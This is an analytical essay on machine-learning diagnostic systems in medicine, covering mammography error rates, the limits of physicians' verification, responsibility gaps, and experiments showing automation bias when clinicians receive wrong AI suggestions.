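# Machine-learning diagnosis and the responsibility of physicians who cannot verify it

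## How diagnostic machines work and why physicians cannot verify their output

Machine-learning diagnosis uses software trained on past cases to turn a patient's data into a diagnosis, a risk score or a flag. These diagnostic systems read X-rays, tissue slides, heart tracings and, more recently, written case notes. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use artificial intelligence (AI), roughly three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. Diagnostic systems match or beat physicians in some tasks. But a physician is normally responsible for the diagnoses she gives, and she often cannot establish that a system's output is correct.

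In *When Doctors and AI Interact*, Verdicchio and Perin (2022) discuss a case in which a diagnostic system fails to mark a cancer in an image, and the physician, relying on the output, gives the patient the all-clear. Suppose that the image is a screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breast of a woman without symptoms, and that by the time the cancer causes symptoms, it is too late for treatment. The system had a good record, and nothing on the screen distinguished this image from the thousands it had cleared correctly. Whether the physician could have caught the error depends on how such a system works.

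### From labelled cases to a threshold

Early diagnostic programs relied on medical knowledge that people had written as explicit rules. Many hospital alerts about dangerous drug interactions still work this way. A physician can judge such an alert quickly because she already knows the medical rule behind it. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, told Knowable Magazine that physicians override about half of these alerts. The risk is that the rules may be incomplete, out of date or wrong.

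In machine learning, nobody writes the rules. Developers first collect labelled cases, meaning images for which they already have the right answer. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports that the training data for a mammography system built by Google came from 76,142 women, most of them British and the rest American.

Developers then train a neural network, a large web of simple mathematical functions whose parameters start out random. According to Verdicchio and Perin, the network classifies a labelled image, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters wherever the answer differs from the label. This repeats until the error rate falls below a level the developers accept.

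The machine produces a score, so somebody has to choose a threshold above which an image counts as suspicious. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, set it separately for each of five British screening services. Using images from women who appeared in no other part of the work, they picked the threshold that caught the most cancers without recalling more women for further tests than the service could tolerate. Google's system shows the physician "normal" or "abnormal" and draws boxes around suspicious regions, but it does not display the scores. She sees the same "normal" result for a cancer that scored just under the threshold as for a breast with nothing suspicious in it.

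The last step is to test the system on unseen cases. Kelly and colleagues ran the finished system on old mammograms from 115,973 women, excluding anyone whose images had been used to develop it, and compared the outputs with the cancers that doctors found over the following 39 months.

A system that does well in one test may not do as well in a new setting. In late 2023 the same team installed the system at 12 London sites, where it ran in the background without affecting anyone's care. With the threshold they had derived from older images, it flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team moved the threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The network was the same, but the mammography machines, the habits of the human readers and the mix of patients had all changed since the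 older images were taken.

### What the error rates mean for one patient

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom a system correctly flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it correctly clears. Kelly and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3%. The counts below apply those rates to the women in their test. The last two digits in the right-hand columns are approximate because the published rates are rounded.

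| | Cancer within 39 months | No cancer | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,082 | 6,496 | 7,578 |
| Cleared | 919 | 107,476 | 108,395 |
| All | 2,001 | 113,972 | 115,973 |

A physician interpreting a single output needs to read the table along its rows. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are ill, here 1,082 of 7,578, or about one in seven. Most flags are false alarms despite the high specificity because healthy women far outnumber ill ones. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared patients who are healthy, here about 99.2%, but a program that cleared every image without examining it would be right 98.3% of the time. A woman in this group had about a 1 in 58 chance of cancer before the reading and about a 1 in 118 chance after the system cleared her.

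The first human reader of the same images did no better, with a sensitivity of 43.7% and a specificity of 95.2%. Both sensitivities are low partly because the count includes cancers found up to three years later, some of which may not have appeared on the image at all.

### What current systems can do

Results in imaging are strongest where radiologists work together with the software. In MASAI, a randomised trial of mammography screening, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with standard reading by two radiologists, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate*. (The trial counted missed cancers over a different period from Kelly and colleagues, so the two sets of figures do not compare directly.)

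Machine diagnosis from case notes relies on large language models, programs that generate text after training on enormous amounts of it. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) gave one of OpenAI's models 143 difficult published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Its list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. They also tested a related model on records from a Boston emergency department. In the final version of that experiment, published in *Science* in April 2026, the model gave the right diagnosis at triage in 67% of 76 cases, compared with 55% and 50% for two experienced physicians. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* collects reservations about the study: the model worked from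 text alone, on patients of a single hospital, and gave second opinions without seeing the patients.

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (2026) describes a more ambitious system, MIRA, which takes histories, orders tests and plans treatment inside a simulated hospital record system. In simulations built on real patient cases, it diagnosed more accurately than physicians did. No hospital was using it at the time, and according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, its base model was already out of date when the paper appeared. The Boston results come from even older models, dating from late 2024.

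### Four obstacles to verification

Verification means establishing that one particular output is correct. A negative predictive value of 99.2% means only that the system's negative results are usually correct. In the missed-cancer case, that figure was accurate but did not help the physician verify the result. Four things prevent her from verifying an individual output.

One reason physicians cannot verify a diagnostic machine's output is opacity, which means that neither the user nor the programmer can state the reasons behind a particular output. Developers can print out every parameter of a network and still be unable to say why it cleared a particular breast, because the parameters do not correspond to anything a radiologist would recognise, such as the outline of a lump. Verdicchio and Perin describe a different kind of system, which detects malformations of the corpus callosum, the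 band of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Researchers chose what it measures, such as area, perimeter and thickness. When the system flags a patient, it also reports how far the measurements would have to shift to fall in the healthy range. A radiologist who doubts the flag can repeat the measurements, which she cannot do with a deep network.

Some philosophers think this matters less than it seems. Funer (2022), in *The Deception of Certainty*, reports Alex John London's argument that physicians may use a reliable treatment without fully understanding it, and that the same should go for software. London points out that physicians long prescribed aspirin with only a rudimentary idea of how it works, and still prescribe lithium that way. Funer accepts that reliability is often enough, but holds that for many decisions a physician must be able to give her patient reasons that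 fit the individual case. Even if London is right that physicians may use an opaque system, his argument doesn't help them tell its few wrong outputs from its many right ones.

Wrong all-clears also take longer to discover than false alarms. A woman whom the system flags can have further imaging and, if necessary, a biopsy, which shows whether she has cancer. Doctors do not biopsy a breast that looks healthy, so a cancer the system missed comes to light later, as an interval cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines this as a cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. A second calculation by Kelly and colleagues shows how much this delay can hide. Their system's sensitivity was 91.3%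 when they counted only the cancers that screening had found, but 54.1% at the same threshold when they added those found during follow-up. In London, the team reset the threshold after two weeks, when they had no outcomes, so they used the recall rate instead.

Models may also use signals that people are unable to see. Regina Barzilay, a computer scientist at MIT who builds mammography models, says in Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* that such models capture patterns too subtle for the human eye. The British data give that some support, because they show that the images contained information the readers had not used. Google's system flagged 25.0% of the interval cancers, all of which the original screening had passed as clear, and in 88% of the cancers it flagged, it pointed to the correct breast. It flagged fewer than 6% of healthy women, so luck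 does not explain the 25.0%.

Showing readers where the system suspected cancer did not always persuade them. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026), by two members of the Google team, describes a follow-up experiment in which 22 readers, working in pairs, settled disputed cases with the system's boxes on the screen. Even after looking where the system pointed, the pairs overruled correct flags in 93 women who had cancer. Most of these cancers were found only between screenings or at the next round. A reader with the right training might be able to see some of the signs, and a panel has good reason to doubt a flag when six out of seven are false, so the result does not prove that the signs were invisible.

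The remaining obstacle is that there are too many images for the available radiologists. The British screening programme has two people read every mammogram, and Xi and Golden estimate that its shortage of radiologists is 30% and will reach 40% by 2028. With enough radiologists, a physician could independently re-read every image, making the whole diagnosis again from the original data.

More working hours would remove only one of the four obstacles, the lack of time. Re-reading does catch errors, since people and machines tend to miss different cancers, but it produces a second opinion with its own error rate. If the physician agrees that the image is clear, the cancer may still be there; the first readers in the British data missed more than half. If she disagrees, she has two conflicting answers and no third source to settle them. More hours would not bring the follow-up forward either.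 She could wait three years for it, but if a cancer was missed, the delay would harm the patient.

### Heat maps and written reasons

Developers have tried to reduce opacity by attaching explanations to outputs. In imaging, the most common kind is a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the result but does not show what the network detected there or why it mattered. A bright patch over a lump could mean that the network responded to the lump's edge, its density, or a flaw in the image at the same spot. Heat maps are even less useful when the network wrongly clears an image, because the cancer will usually be in a part that was not highlighted.

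Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, was harsher in the same Undark article. He said such explanations often show no real connection between the data and the output, and that people choose the picture that matches what they hoped to find. Barzilay disagreed and called the black-box problem a myth. She said that methods for interpreting networks exist, and that doctors rely every day on scanners whose workings they do not understand. Her second point is the same as London's. The British figures suggest caution about her first point, even for Google's boxes. These boxes are part of how the system computes its score, so they ought to be better evidence than a heat map drawn afterwards. But among the interval cancers the system flagged correctly, it located the precise lesion in only 58.1%. In the other cases, a physician who checked the flag by inspecting the boxes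 would have looked at the wrong spot and might reasonably have dismissed a correct warning.

An explanation can also make things worse. Verdicchio and Perin imagine a clinician who studies the highlighted area and so neglects the part of the image where the disease is. They connect this with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it.

Language models write out the reasons for their diagnoses in prose. Brodeur and colleagues had physicians rate the reasoning in 80 such answers on a validated ten-point scale, and 78 got full marks, compared with 28 of 80 for experienced physicians. The scale measures how well a text documents clinical reasoning, but no rating of the text can show whether the stated reasons produced the diagnosis. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London, one of the experts the Science Media Centre consulted, warned that fluency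 makes a wrong answer more dangerous.

### From assistive to autonomous systems

How much this matters to a patient depends on the physician's role between the output and the treatment. A physician must review an assistive system's output before it takes effect, while an autonomous system's output takes effect without a physician reviewing that case. In 2020 Danielle Bitterman and colleagues proposed a finer scale, borrowed from self-driving vehicles. Verdicchio and Perin list its five levels as data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. At the middle level, the system acts and a clinician stands by as backup. *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* restates the scale's criteria, which are who monitors the patient and responds, whether a backup decision-maker is available,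 and how narrow the setting is in which the system operates.

The same article puts IDx-DR, which screens the retina for diabetic eye disease, at the top level. That seems too high, since Bitterman and colleagues meant the top level for a system that could work alone in any medical setting, and IDx-DR does only one job. More recent scales classify systems by how much authority the software has. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* separates its lower levels by whether the software only annotates an image or makes a recommendation that a dentist must approve.

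Verdicchio and Perin object to the whole approach because a scale from clinician to machine suggests that responsibility shifts from the clinician to the developer, and it leaves out everyone else. A missed diagnosis could originate with any of the people or companies involved. For the corpus callosum system, Verdicchio and Perin count the maker of the scanner, the supplier of the image-processing software, those who maintain the reference brain atlas, the researchers who chose the measurements, the programmers and the clinician. A deep network adds those who set its structure and those who supplied the training images.

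### Four senses of responsibility

"Responsible" can mean more than having caused a harm. Everyone whose act or omission contributed to a harm is causally responsible for it, which in the missed-cancer case may include whoever set the threshold. People are morally responsible for an outcome when it is fitting to blame or praise them for it, and a person can help cause a death without deserving blame. Professional duty is what a role requires, such as the care a radiologist owes each patient, and a radiologist can meet it in full and still miss a cancer. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm, and the law can impose it on a hospital or manufacturer that did nothing blameworthy. The woman whose cancer the system missed may therefore have a claim to compensation even if no person meets the usual conditions for blame, a situation philosophers call a responsibility gap.

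## The argument that checking every diagnosis defeats the purpose

One way to avoid a responsibility gap is to have a physician check every output before it takes effect, so that a person has approved each diagnosis, including the wrong ones. Cios, Krawczyk and colleagues (2019) argue in *Uniqueness of Medical Data Mining* that every suggestion from a diagnostic algorithm "must be verified by a human expert", partly because they doubt that anyone could always prove who was at fault for a wrong diagnosis.

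Their other reasons concern accuracy. A system is reliable only for patients who resemble those it was trained on, so a model trained on Asian patients may be entirely wrong about African patients. A physician might recognise an unusual patient whom the system classifies as routine. Cancers also mutate and influenza viruses drift, so a model trained on last year's data may fail this year.

But in the same paper, Cios and colleagues praise the retinal screening software IDx-DR for shortening waiting times, even though its use breaks the rule. The software refers only patients who test positive to an ophthalmologist. This saves time because no ophthalmologist verifies the negative results.

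More recent defences ask a lot of the physician. *Clinical AI in Radiology* recommends that radiologists review and correct outputs before these influence care, so that they remain responsible for the final reading. According to *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, a clinician should check the input data, the system's intended use, the setting in which developers validated it, the evidence behind the output, and whether the output fits the patient's history and examination. A radiologist with a hundred mammograms to read would probably spend longer on these checks than on reading the mammograms without the system.

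### The dilemma

The argument against the rule goes as follows.

1. Hospitals use diagnostic systems to save physicians' time.
2. The rule requires a physician to verify every output.
3. Independent re-reading takes as long as diagnosing the patient without the system.
4. Anything quicker, such as a glance at the image and the result, does not establish whether the output is correct.
5. So a physician who follows the rule saves no time, and a physician who saves time is not following the rule.

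Hart (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in pathology*, describes the same choice for pathologists. A pathologist who receives an opaque recommendation can accept it without understanding it or go through the whole tissue slide again. Hart says that if the check takes as much effort as the original task, the system has only redistributed the work.

W. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, applies the argument to places without a specialist. Suppose a clinic buys software to do an ophthalmologist's work, but the software is safe only if an ophthalmologist double-checks it. In that case, he told Michigan Law, "you just lost the value of the tool".

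### How much time a check can save

The time at stake is easy to write down:

> saving = number of cases × (unaided reading time − checking time) − cost of the system

Training and troubleshooting take working time. Hart describes a tool that saves two minutes per case but needs 15 minutes of troubleshooting a day, and he calls its benefit minimal. But the benefit depends on how busy the department is. The tool breaks even at seven or eight cases a day, and a pathologist with 60 cases a day would save an hour and three-quarters.

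If a physician checks each diagnosis by re-reading the case independently, checking takes as long as reading without the system. The hospital saves no time, however many cases there are, and loses whatever the system costs. Checking can even take longer than diagnosing, because a physician who disagrees with the output has to work out why. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, found that some tools that issue alerts or flag images increased clinicians' workload. It offers the burden of verification only as a hypothesis to explain the increase.

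Hart also compares two imaginary tools. One is 95% accurate and takes 30 minutes per case to verify, and the other is 90% accurate and takes 30 seconds. He thinks the less accurate tool may be far more valuable. Over 100 cases, checking would take 50 hours with the first tool and 50 minutes with the second. But the second would make ten errors instead of five, so it is the better tool only if a 30-second check catches most of them.

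### How a check can make diagnoses worse

For a diagnosis with only two possible answers, such as cancer or no cancer, overriding a wrong output always produces the right answer, and overriding a right output always produces a wrong one. The effect of checking on accuracy is therefore:

> change = P(machine wrong) × P(override if wrong) − P(machine right) × P(override if right)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a machine is right in 95% of cases, and that the physician who checks it corrects 40% of its errors and overrides 3% of its correct outputs. In 10,000 cases, the machine makes 500 errors, and she corrects 200 of them. She also overrides 285 of its 9,500 correct outputs. Accuracy falls from 95% to 94.15%, even though she is far more likely to override a wrong output than a right one.

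To break even, she could override no more than about 2.1% of the correct outputs. There are 19 right outputs for every wrong one, so she must be at least 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. If the machine were right 99% of the time, she would have to be at least 99 times as likely. So as the machine improves, the physician must be better at telling wrong outputs from right ones to improve on its results.

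Independent re-reading has the same problem. If a physician makes the whole diagnosis again and always goes by her own answer, the final accuracy is hers and the machine contributes nothing. If she is right 90% of the time, the final diagnoses will be five percentage points less accurate than this machine's. To do better than both, she has to know when to trust her own reading and when to trust the machine's.

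*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that in some tests of medical reasoning, AI systems alone did better than people who had access to them, although such tests cover only a small part of medical practice.

One weakness of the formula is that it counts all errors equally. Cios and colleagues regard telling a sick patient she is healthy as the worst mistake a system can make. If the 200 errors the physician corrected were all missed cancers, and the 285 she introduced were healthy women called back for another X-ray, many patients would accept the exchange.

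### Looking for the cancers a system missed

The exchange is less attractive when the system clears only the images it rates as clearly normal. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10,000 women attend screening and 60 of them have cancer. The system clears 6,000 images, which include 1.2 of the cancers on average. If a radiologist re-reads the cleared images and finds half of those cancers, she finds an average of 0.6, or one per 10,000 readings.

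If she re-read 50 cleared images a day for 200 working days, those images would include two cancers, and she would miss one of them. If she also recalled 1% of the women, about 100 would have further tests for each cancer she found. The 4,000 images that the system did not clear contain 58.8 cancers, about one in every 68. An extra minute spent on one of those images is more than 70 times as likely to go to a woman with cancer as a minute spent on a cleared image.

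Clinicians may not catch even half of the errors. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that when a system rarely errs, clinicians may grow less vigilant and miss the few errors it makes.

The example depends on a very cautious system. In Kelly and colleagues' British test, 919 of the 108,395 women whom the system cleared turned out to have cancer. A checker who found half of those cancers would find one in every 236 readings, and few people would call that a waste of time. The real rate would probably be lower, since some of the cancers may not have been visible on the image. Whether checking every diagnosis is worthwhile depends on how many errors there are to find, and a hospital has to know that number before it stops checking.

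### When checking is quicker than diagnosing

Physicians can verify many positive findings without a full re-reading, so the dilemma's assumption that verification always requires one is false. A radiologist may search a wrist X-ray for a minute before she notices a hairline fracture, but she can confirm it in seconds once a system has pointed to it.

Whether checking every diagnosis defeats the purpose depends on the form of the output. Hart notes that a pathologist can quickly confirm a suspicious spot at given coordinates on a slide, but cannot efficiently verify a bare "71% probability of cancer". Paige Prostate, a program for prostate biopsies, gives coordinates. Hart reports that when 16 pathologists used it on 610 biopsies, errors in detecting cancer fell by 70%, and that in routine use it shortened reporting time by about 20%. Pathologists still signed every report, so they saved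 a modest amount of time while reviewing every case.

*Reinventing the echocardiography workflow* makes a similar distinction for ultrasound images of the heart. A cardiologist can check a program's outline of a heart chamber against the chamber in the image. When a program predicts a disease directly from the video, she may have nothing familiar to check, even with a heat map.

Physicians can also check an output against information the system didn't have. Some programs analyze only the tissue image and flag harmless reactive changes as possible lymphoma. In one series that Hart cites, up to 40% of the alerts came from such changes or from flaws in the slide, and a pathologist who knew the context would have dismissed them at once. Checking an output this way is still verification, and it takes far less time than making a new diagnosis.

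Neither shortcut helps with the missed cancer. To confirm that a wrist has no fracture, the radiologist has to search all of it, which was the original task. Confirming one fracture doesn't rule out a second. And a woman who comes for routine screening has no symptoms to contradict an all-clear. The dilemma therefore remains for negative results, which make up most of the work in screening. The system in the British test cleared 93% of the women.

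Measurements are an intermediate case. Lunit SCOPE PD-L1 measures how much of the protein PD-L1 a tumour expresses, which helps doctors decide whether immunotherapy is suitable. Hart reports that the tool cut reading time by 32% in validation studies. A pathologist can probably see at a glance that a tumour is nearer 60% than 5%. But treatment depends on thresholds of 1%, 5% and 50%, and pathologists disagree most near them, so a quick check is least reliable where an error would change the treatment.

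Sometimes a second program can do the checking. Virtual staining software predicts what a tissue sample would look like if treated with a special dye. To verify every prediction, a laboratory would have to dye the real tissue each time, which would make the software pointless. Hart describes a companion program, AQuA, that compares the predicted images with known patterns of error and detects 99.8% of the false ones in one or two seconds per field. This makes checking fast enough, but the pathologist now depends on a second system whose individual outputs she cannot verify either.

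### When the purpose is accuracy

Some health providers use diagnostic systems to catch mistakes rather than to save time. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes one such system, AI Consult, used by the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health. The clinician diagnoses the patient herself while the program monitors the medical record. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow if it has advice and red if she needs to review her decision. In a study of 39,849 visits, clinicians with the program made fewer errors than those without it.

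The time argument is not an objection to this arrangement. The clinician does all her usual work and also reads some alerts, so she probably loses time by the time formula, but the clinic accepts this in return for better care. The accuracy formula still applies, with the roles reversed. If the program's false warnings led clinicians to abandon more correct diagnoses than its true warnings helped them reach, care would get worse. For a system meant to improve accuracy, the argument therefore holds only if people cannot tell good corrections from bad ones, and only experiments can show whether they can.

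Price (2024) points out in *Comment on Chapters 1 and 4* that a human reviewer may serve purposes other than catching errors. Patients may feel that a machine's decision offends their dignity, or may want someone who puts their own case ahead of the system's overall performance. Physicians may want to keep control to protect their jobs and prestige. A physician who explains a result kindly does something valuable even if she could not have detected an error in it. But a hospital that keeps her for this reason should not count her as a safeguard against wrong diagnoses.

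### Reviewing only the uncertain cases

Hospitals could also have physicians review only the outputs most likely to be wrong. Many systems can give a confidence score with each output, and Cios and colleagues themselves suggest such scores to help physicians who cannot tell whether a diagnosis is correct. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes a program for prostate scans that clears some patients on its own but sends uncertain cases to a radiologist. Users can also refer a case if the image is poor or doesn't seem to match the output.

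The accuracy formula shows why this can work. Take the same 10,000 cases and the same physician, who catches 40% of errors and overrides 3% of correct outputs. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the machine marks 2,000 cases as uncertain and that these contain 400 of its 500 errors.

| Cases the physician reviews | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
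| None | 0 | 0 | 95.00% |
| All 10,000 | 200 | 285 | 94.15% |
| The 2,000 uncertain ones | 160 | 48 | 96.12% |

A physician who reviews only the uncertain cases does a fifth of the work and leaves patients better off than if she had reviewed everyone. Those cases have only four right outputs for every wrong one, so she doesn't need to be as good at telling them apart.

The difficulty is that no physician sees the 100 errors that the machine makes with confidence, and some of these may involve the unusual patients that defenders of universal checking worry about most. Cios and colleagues describe an experiment in which a network classified an image that looked like television static to people as a peacock, with 99.6% confidence. A confidence score is useful only if it falls when the input is unfamiliar.

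Another way to choose which cases to check is by the harm an error could do. *Balancing Innovation and Control* accepts that checking every output is not always practical or necessary and proposes oversight in proportion to the potential harm. It still favours human review for diagnosis, triage and treatment, where errors are most dangerous, so this approach would save radiologists little checking.

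Some clinicians may already be choosing informally which output to check. In a survey about software that drafts clinical notes, users said they verified 70% of the text on average. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* leaves open whether they concentrated on the riskier passages or had become complacent.

Having physicians review only the model's low-confidence diagnoses means accepting that checking every diagnosis defeats the purpose. Someone must still answer for errors in the high-confidence diagnoses, and it would be odd to hold a physician who never saw them responsible.

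### Auditing the system instead of the case

A hospital can also check a random sample of outputs, instead of every one, to see whether the system is working as it should. Price favours such spot-checking. He describes an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where its developers had trained it but failed at others, because it had learned features of the hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. A radiologist looking at one output would have had little chance of noticing this, but a comparison between hospitals revealed it.

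Random samples are much less informative when the disease is rare. Suppose the system in the screening example broke down completely and cleared 6,000 images at random. The cleared images would include about 36 cancers instead of 1.2. A random sample of 300 would contain 1.8 cancers on average, and an auditor who detects half of them would find 0.9. She would have a 41% chance of finding none and reporting nothing wrong.

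Other measures can detect a breakdown sooner. One is the share of women whom the system flags, which led the team in London to reset its threshold before it had any outcomes. A hospital can also test a system on old images whose outcomes it already knows. Price (2026) observes in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed, so a hospital should not wait for complaints.

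Audits may protect later patients, but they don't verify the output for the current patient. They may work better than universal checking if the rule is meant to keep the overall error rate low, but they cannot replace it if the rule is meant to ensure that somebody has verified each patient's diagnosis.

### Physicians as the last safeguard

Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, published by the BMJ, argue that the rule shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. ("Clinician in the loop" usually means that a clinician approves an output before anyone acts on it.) They imagine an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a cyst to be harmless, while the software flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her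 decision, and if the software was right, the patient suffers a delay for which she may be liable.

Their broader objection is that review rests on the fragile assumption that clinicians already short of time and attention can both care for patients and reliably catch the errors of complex systems. Abulibdeh and colleagues agree in a *Lancet* viewpoint, which describes most such oversight as symbolic, according to a summary in HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026).

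The thyroid example supports only part of this. The endocrinologist has already examined the patient and reached her own diagnosis, so she isn't short of time or information. Disagreeing is hard because she faces paperwork and the threat of liability if she overrides the flag, but not if she follows it. In terms of the accuracy formula, these incentives make her less likely to override false alarms, even those she recognises. Changing the incentives could fix that without removing her from the decision.

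The best reply to the critique starts from this possibility. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises an article by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, who agree that a clinician's presence is not enough. They argue that her judgement can protect patients if she understands the system, has time to assess its outputs, has the authority to challenge them and can intervene in practice. Hospitals would have to provide for these conditions when they buy a system and throughout its use. The endocrinologist lacks that authority, and a hospital could give it to her by supporting well-founded overrides.

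Time is harder to provide, because a hospital that gives its radiologists enough time to assess every all-clear loses the savings it hoped for. The reply therefore works for systems meant to improve accuracy, and for positive findings that a physician can confirm quickly, but it doesn't justify universal checking where the aim is to clear thousands of normal images with too few radiologists.

Price goes further and doubts that a suitable physician will be there at all. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2025) distinguishes central oversight by regulators, local oversight by hospitals and oversight by individual clinicians, and he argues that clinicians are poorly prepared for their part. They lack time, many never learned how such systems fail, and they are prone to automation bias. In his 2024 comment, he says that regulators and designers tend to imagine an expert with plenty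 of time. A system built around that expert may fail where none is available, and those are often the places that need the system most.

The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* sets out his short-term and long-term proposals. In the short term, while clinicians remain involved, hospitals should give them clear and limited tasks, with training and support. In the longer term, developers should test systems with minimal help from clinicians, to show that the systems are safe where medical expertise is scarce, and experts should audit the systems after release.

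Van de Sande and colleagues' conditions are again the best reply, since poor oversight today doesn't prove that oversight must be poor. But a rural clinic that has no ophthalmologist cannot meet those conditions by giving an ophthalmologist more time or authority. In such a clinic, the realistic alternative to an unchecked diagnosis may be no diagnosis, and a system could do some good even if it were less accurate than a specialist.

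Price acknowledges that many small or poorly funded hospitals lack the expertise, equipment and staff to test and monitor a system locally, which is a more serious difficulty for his plan. A clinic with nobody to check individual diagnoses probably also has nobody to notice if the system stops working well on its patients. Price hopes that academic medical centres, policymakers and non-governmental organisations will develop shared standards. These could specify what the clinic should monitor, but someone outside it would probably have to do the monitoring.

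## Experiments on physicians who check machine diagnoses

The accuracy formula requires measuring how often physicians override a machine's wrong outputs and how often they override its right ones. Both rates are hard to measure in a clinic because nobody knows at the time which outputs are wrong. Researchers therefore give physicians cases with known answers, and in many experiments they plant wrong outputs among the right ones.

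### Wrong suggestions on medical images

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes the best-known of these experiments, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how strongly a mammogram suggests cancer. With each image they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product, although no such product existed. The first ten ratings were correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

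| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The figures don't show how they would have done without suggestions, so part of the gap between their accuracy with right and wrong suggestions may be due to the right ones helping rather than the wrong ones doing harm. Choosing a wrong category also doesn't always mean missing a cancer, since some neighbouring categories lead to the same care.

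*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers looked at 20 brain scans twice, once with the software's marks and once without. On some scans, the software had marked a harmless variation in a blood vessel as a possible aneurysm (a dangerous bulge in the vessel wall). Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 with them. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Thirty readings per group are too few to show that experience fully protects readers from being misled by false marks, and in the mammography experiment it clearly did not.

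In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians, including nurse practitioners and physician assistants, written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused each case. Each clinician saw two cases without a model and six with one, and in three of those six the model was systematically biased.

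Clinicians' unaided accuracy was 73.0%. An ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, and a biased model lowered it by 11.3, about four times as much. On these figures, clinicians would be more accurate overall with the predictions than without them if fewer than about one in five came from the biased model.

About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map with each prediction. The biased model lowered accuracy by 9.1 points with heat maps and 11.3 points without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* adds that the heat maps showed the models relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Accuracy still fell even though the clinicians could see this evidence that the prediction was unreliable.

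### Wrong advice from language models

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial designed to measure automation bias among physicians who use ChatGPT. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. One group had access to the original recommendations. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

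*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians with the original advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice.

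The advice contained errors in only half of the second group's cases, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice the average, or 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss would be larger still among those who did. The trial confirms the earlier imaging results for a different kind of system and for physicians with relevant training. But it had no group without advice, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

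In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used the machine's own errors instead of planting them. Their system, CORA, searches guidelines and textbooks, answers a question about skin disease and cites the passages it used. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer, judged whether the cited passages supported it, and kept or changed their own answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

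In 48 decisions, the physician's initial answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Physicians gave up the right answer in 17 of them. They did so in 15 of the 23 decisions where they thought a citation supported CORA's answer, and in 2 of the 25 where no citation seemed to support it.

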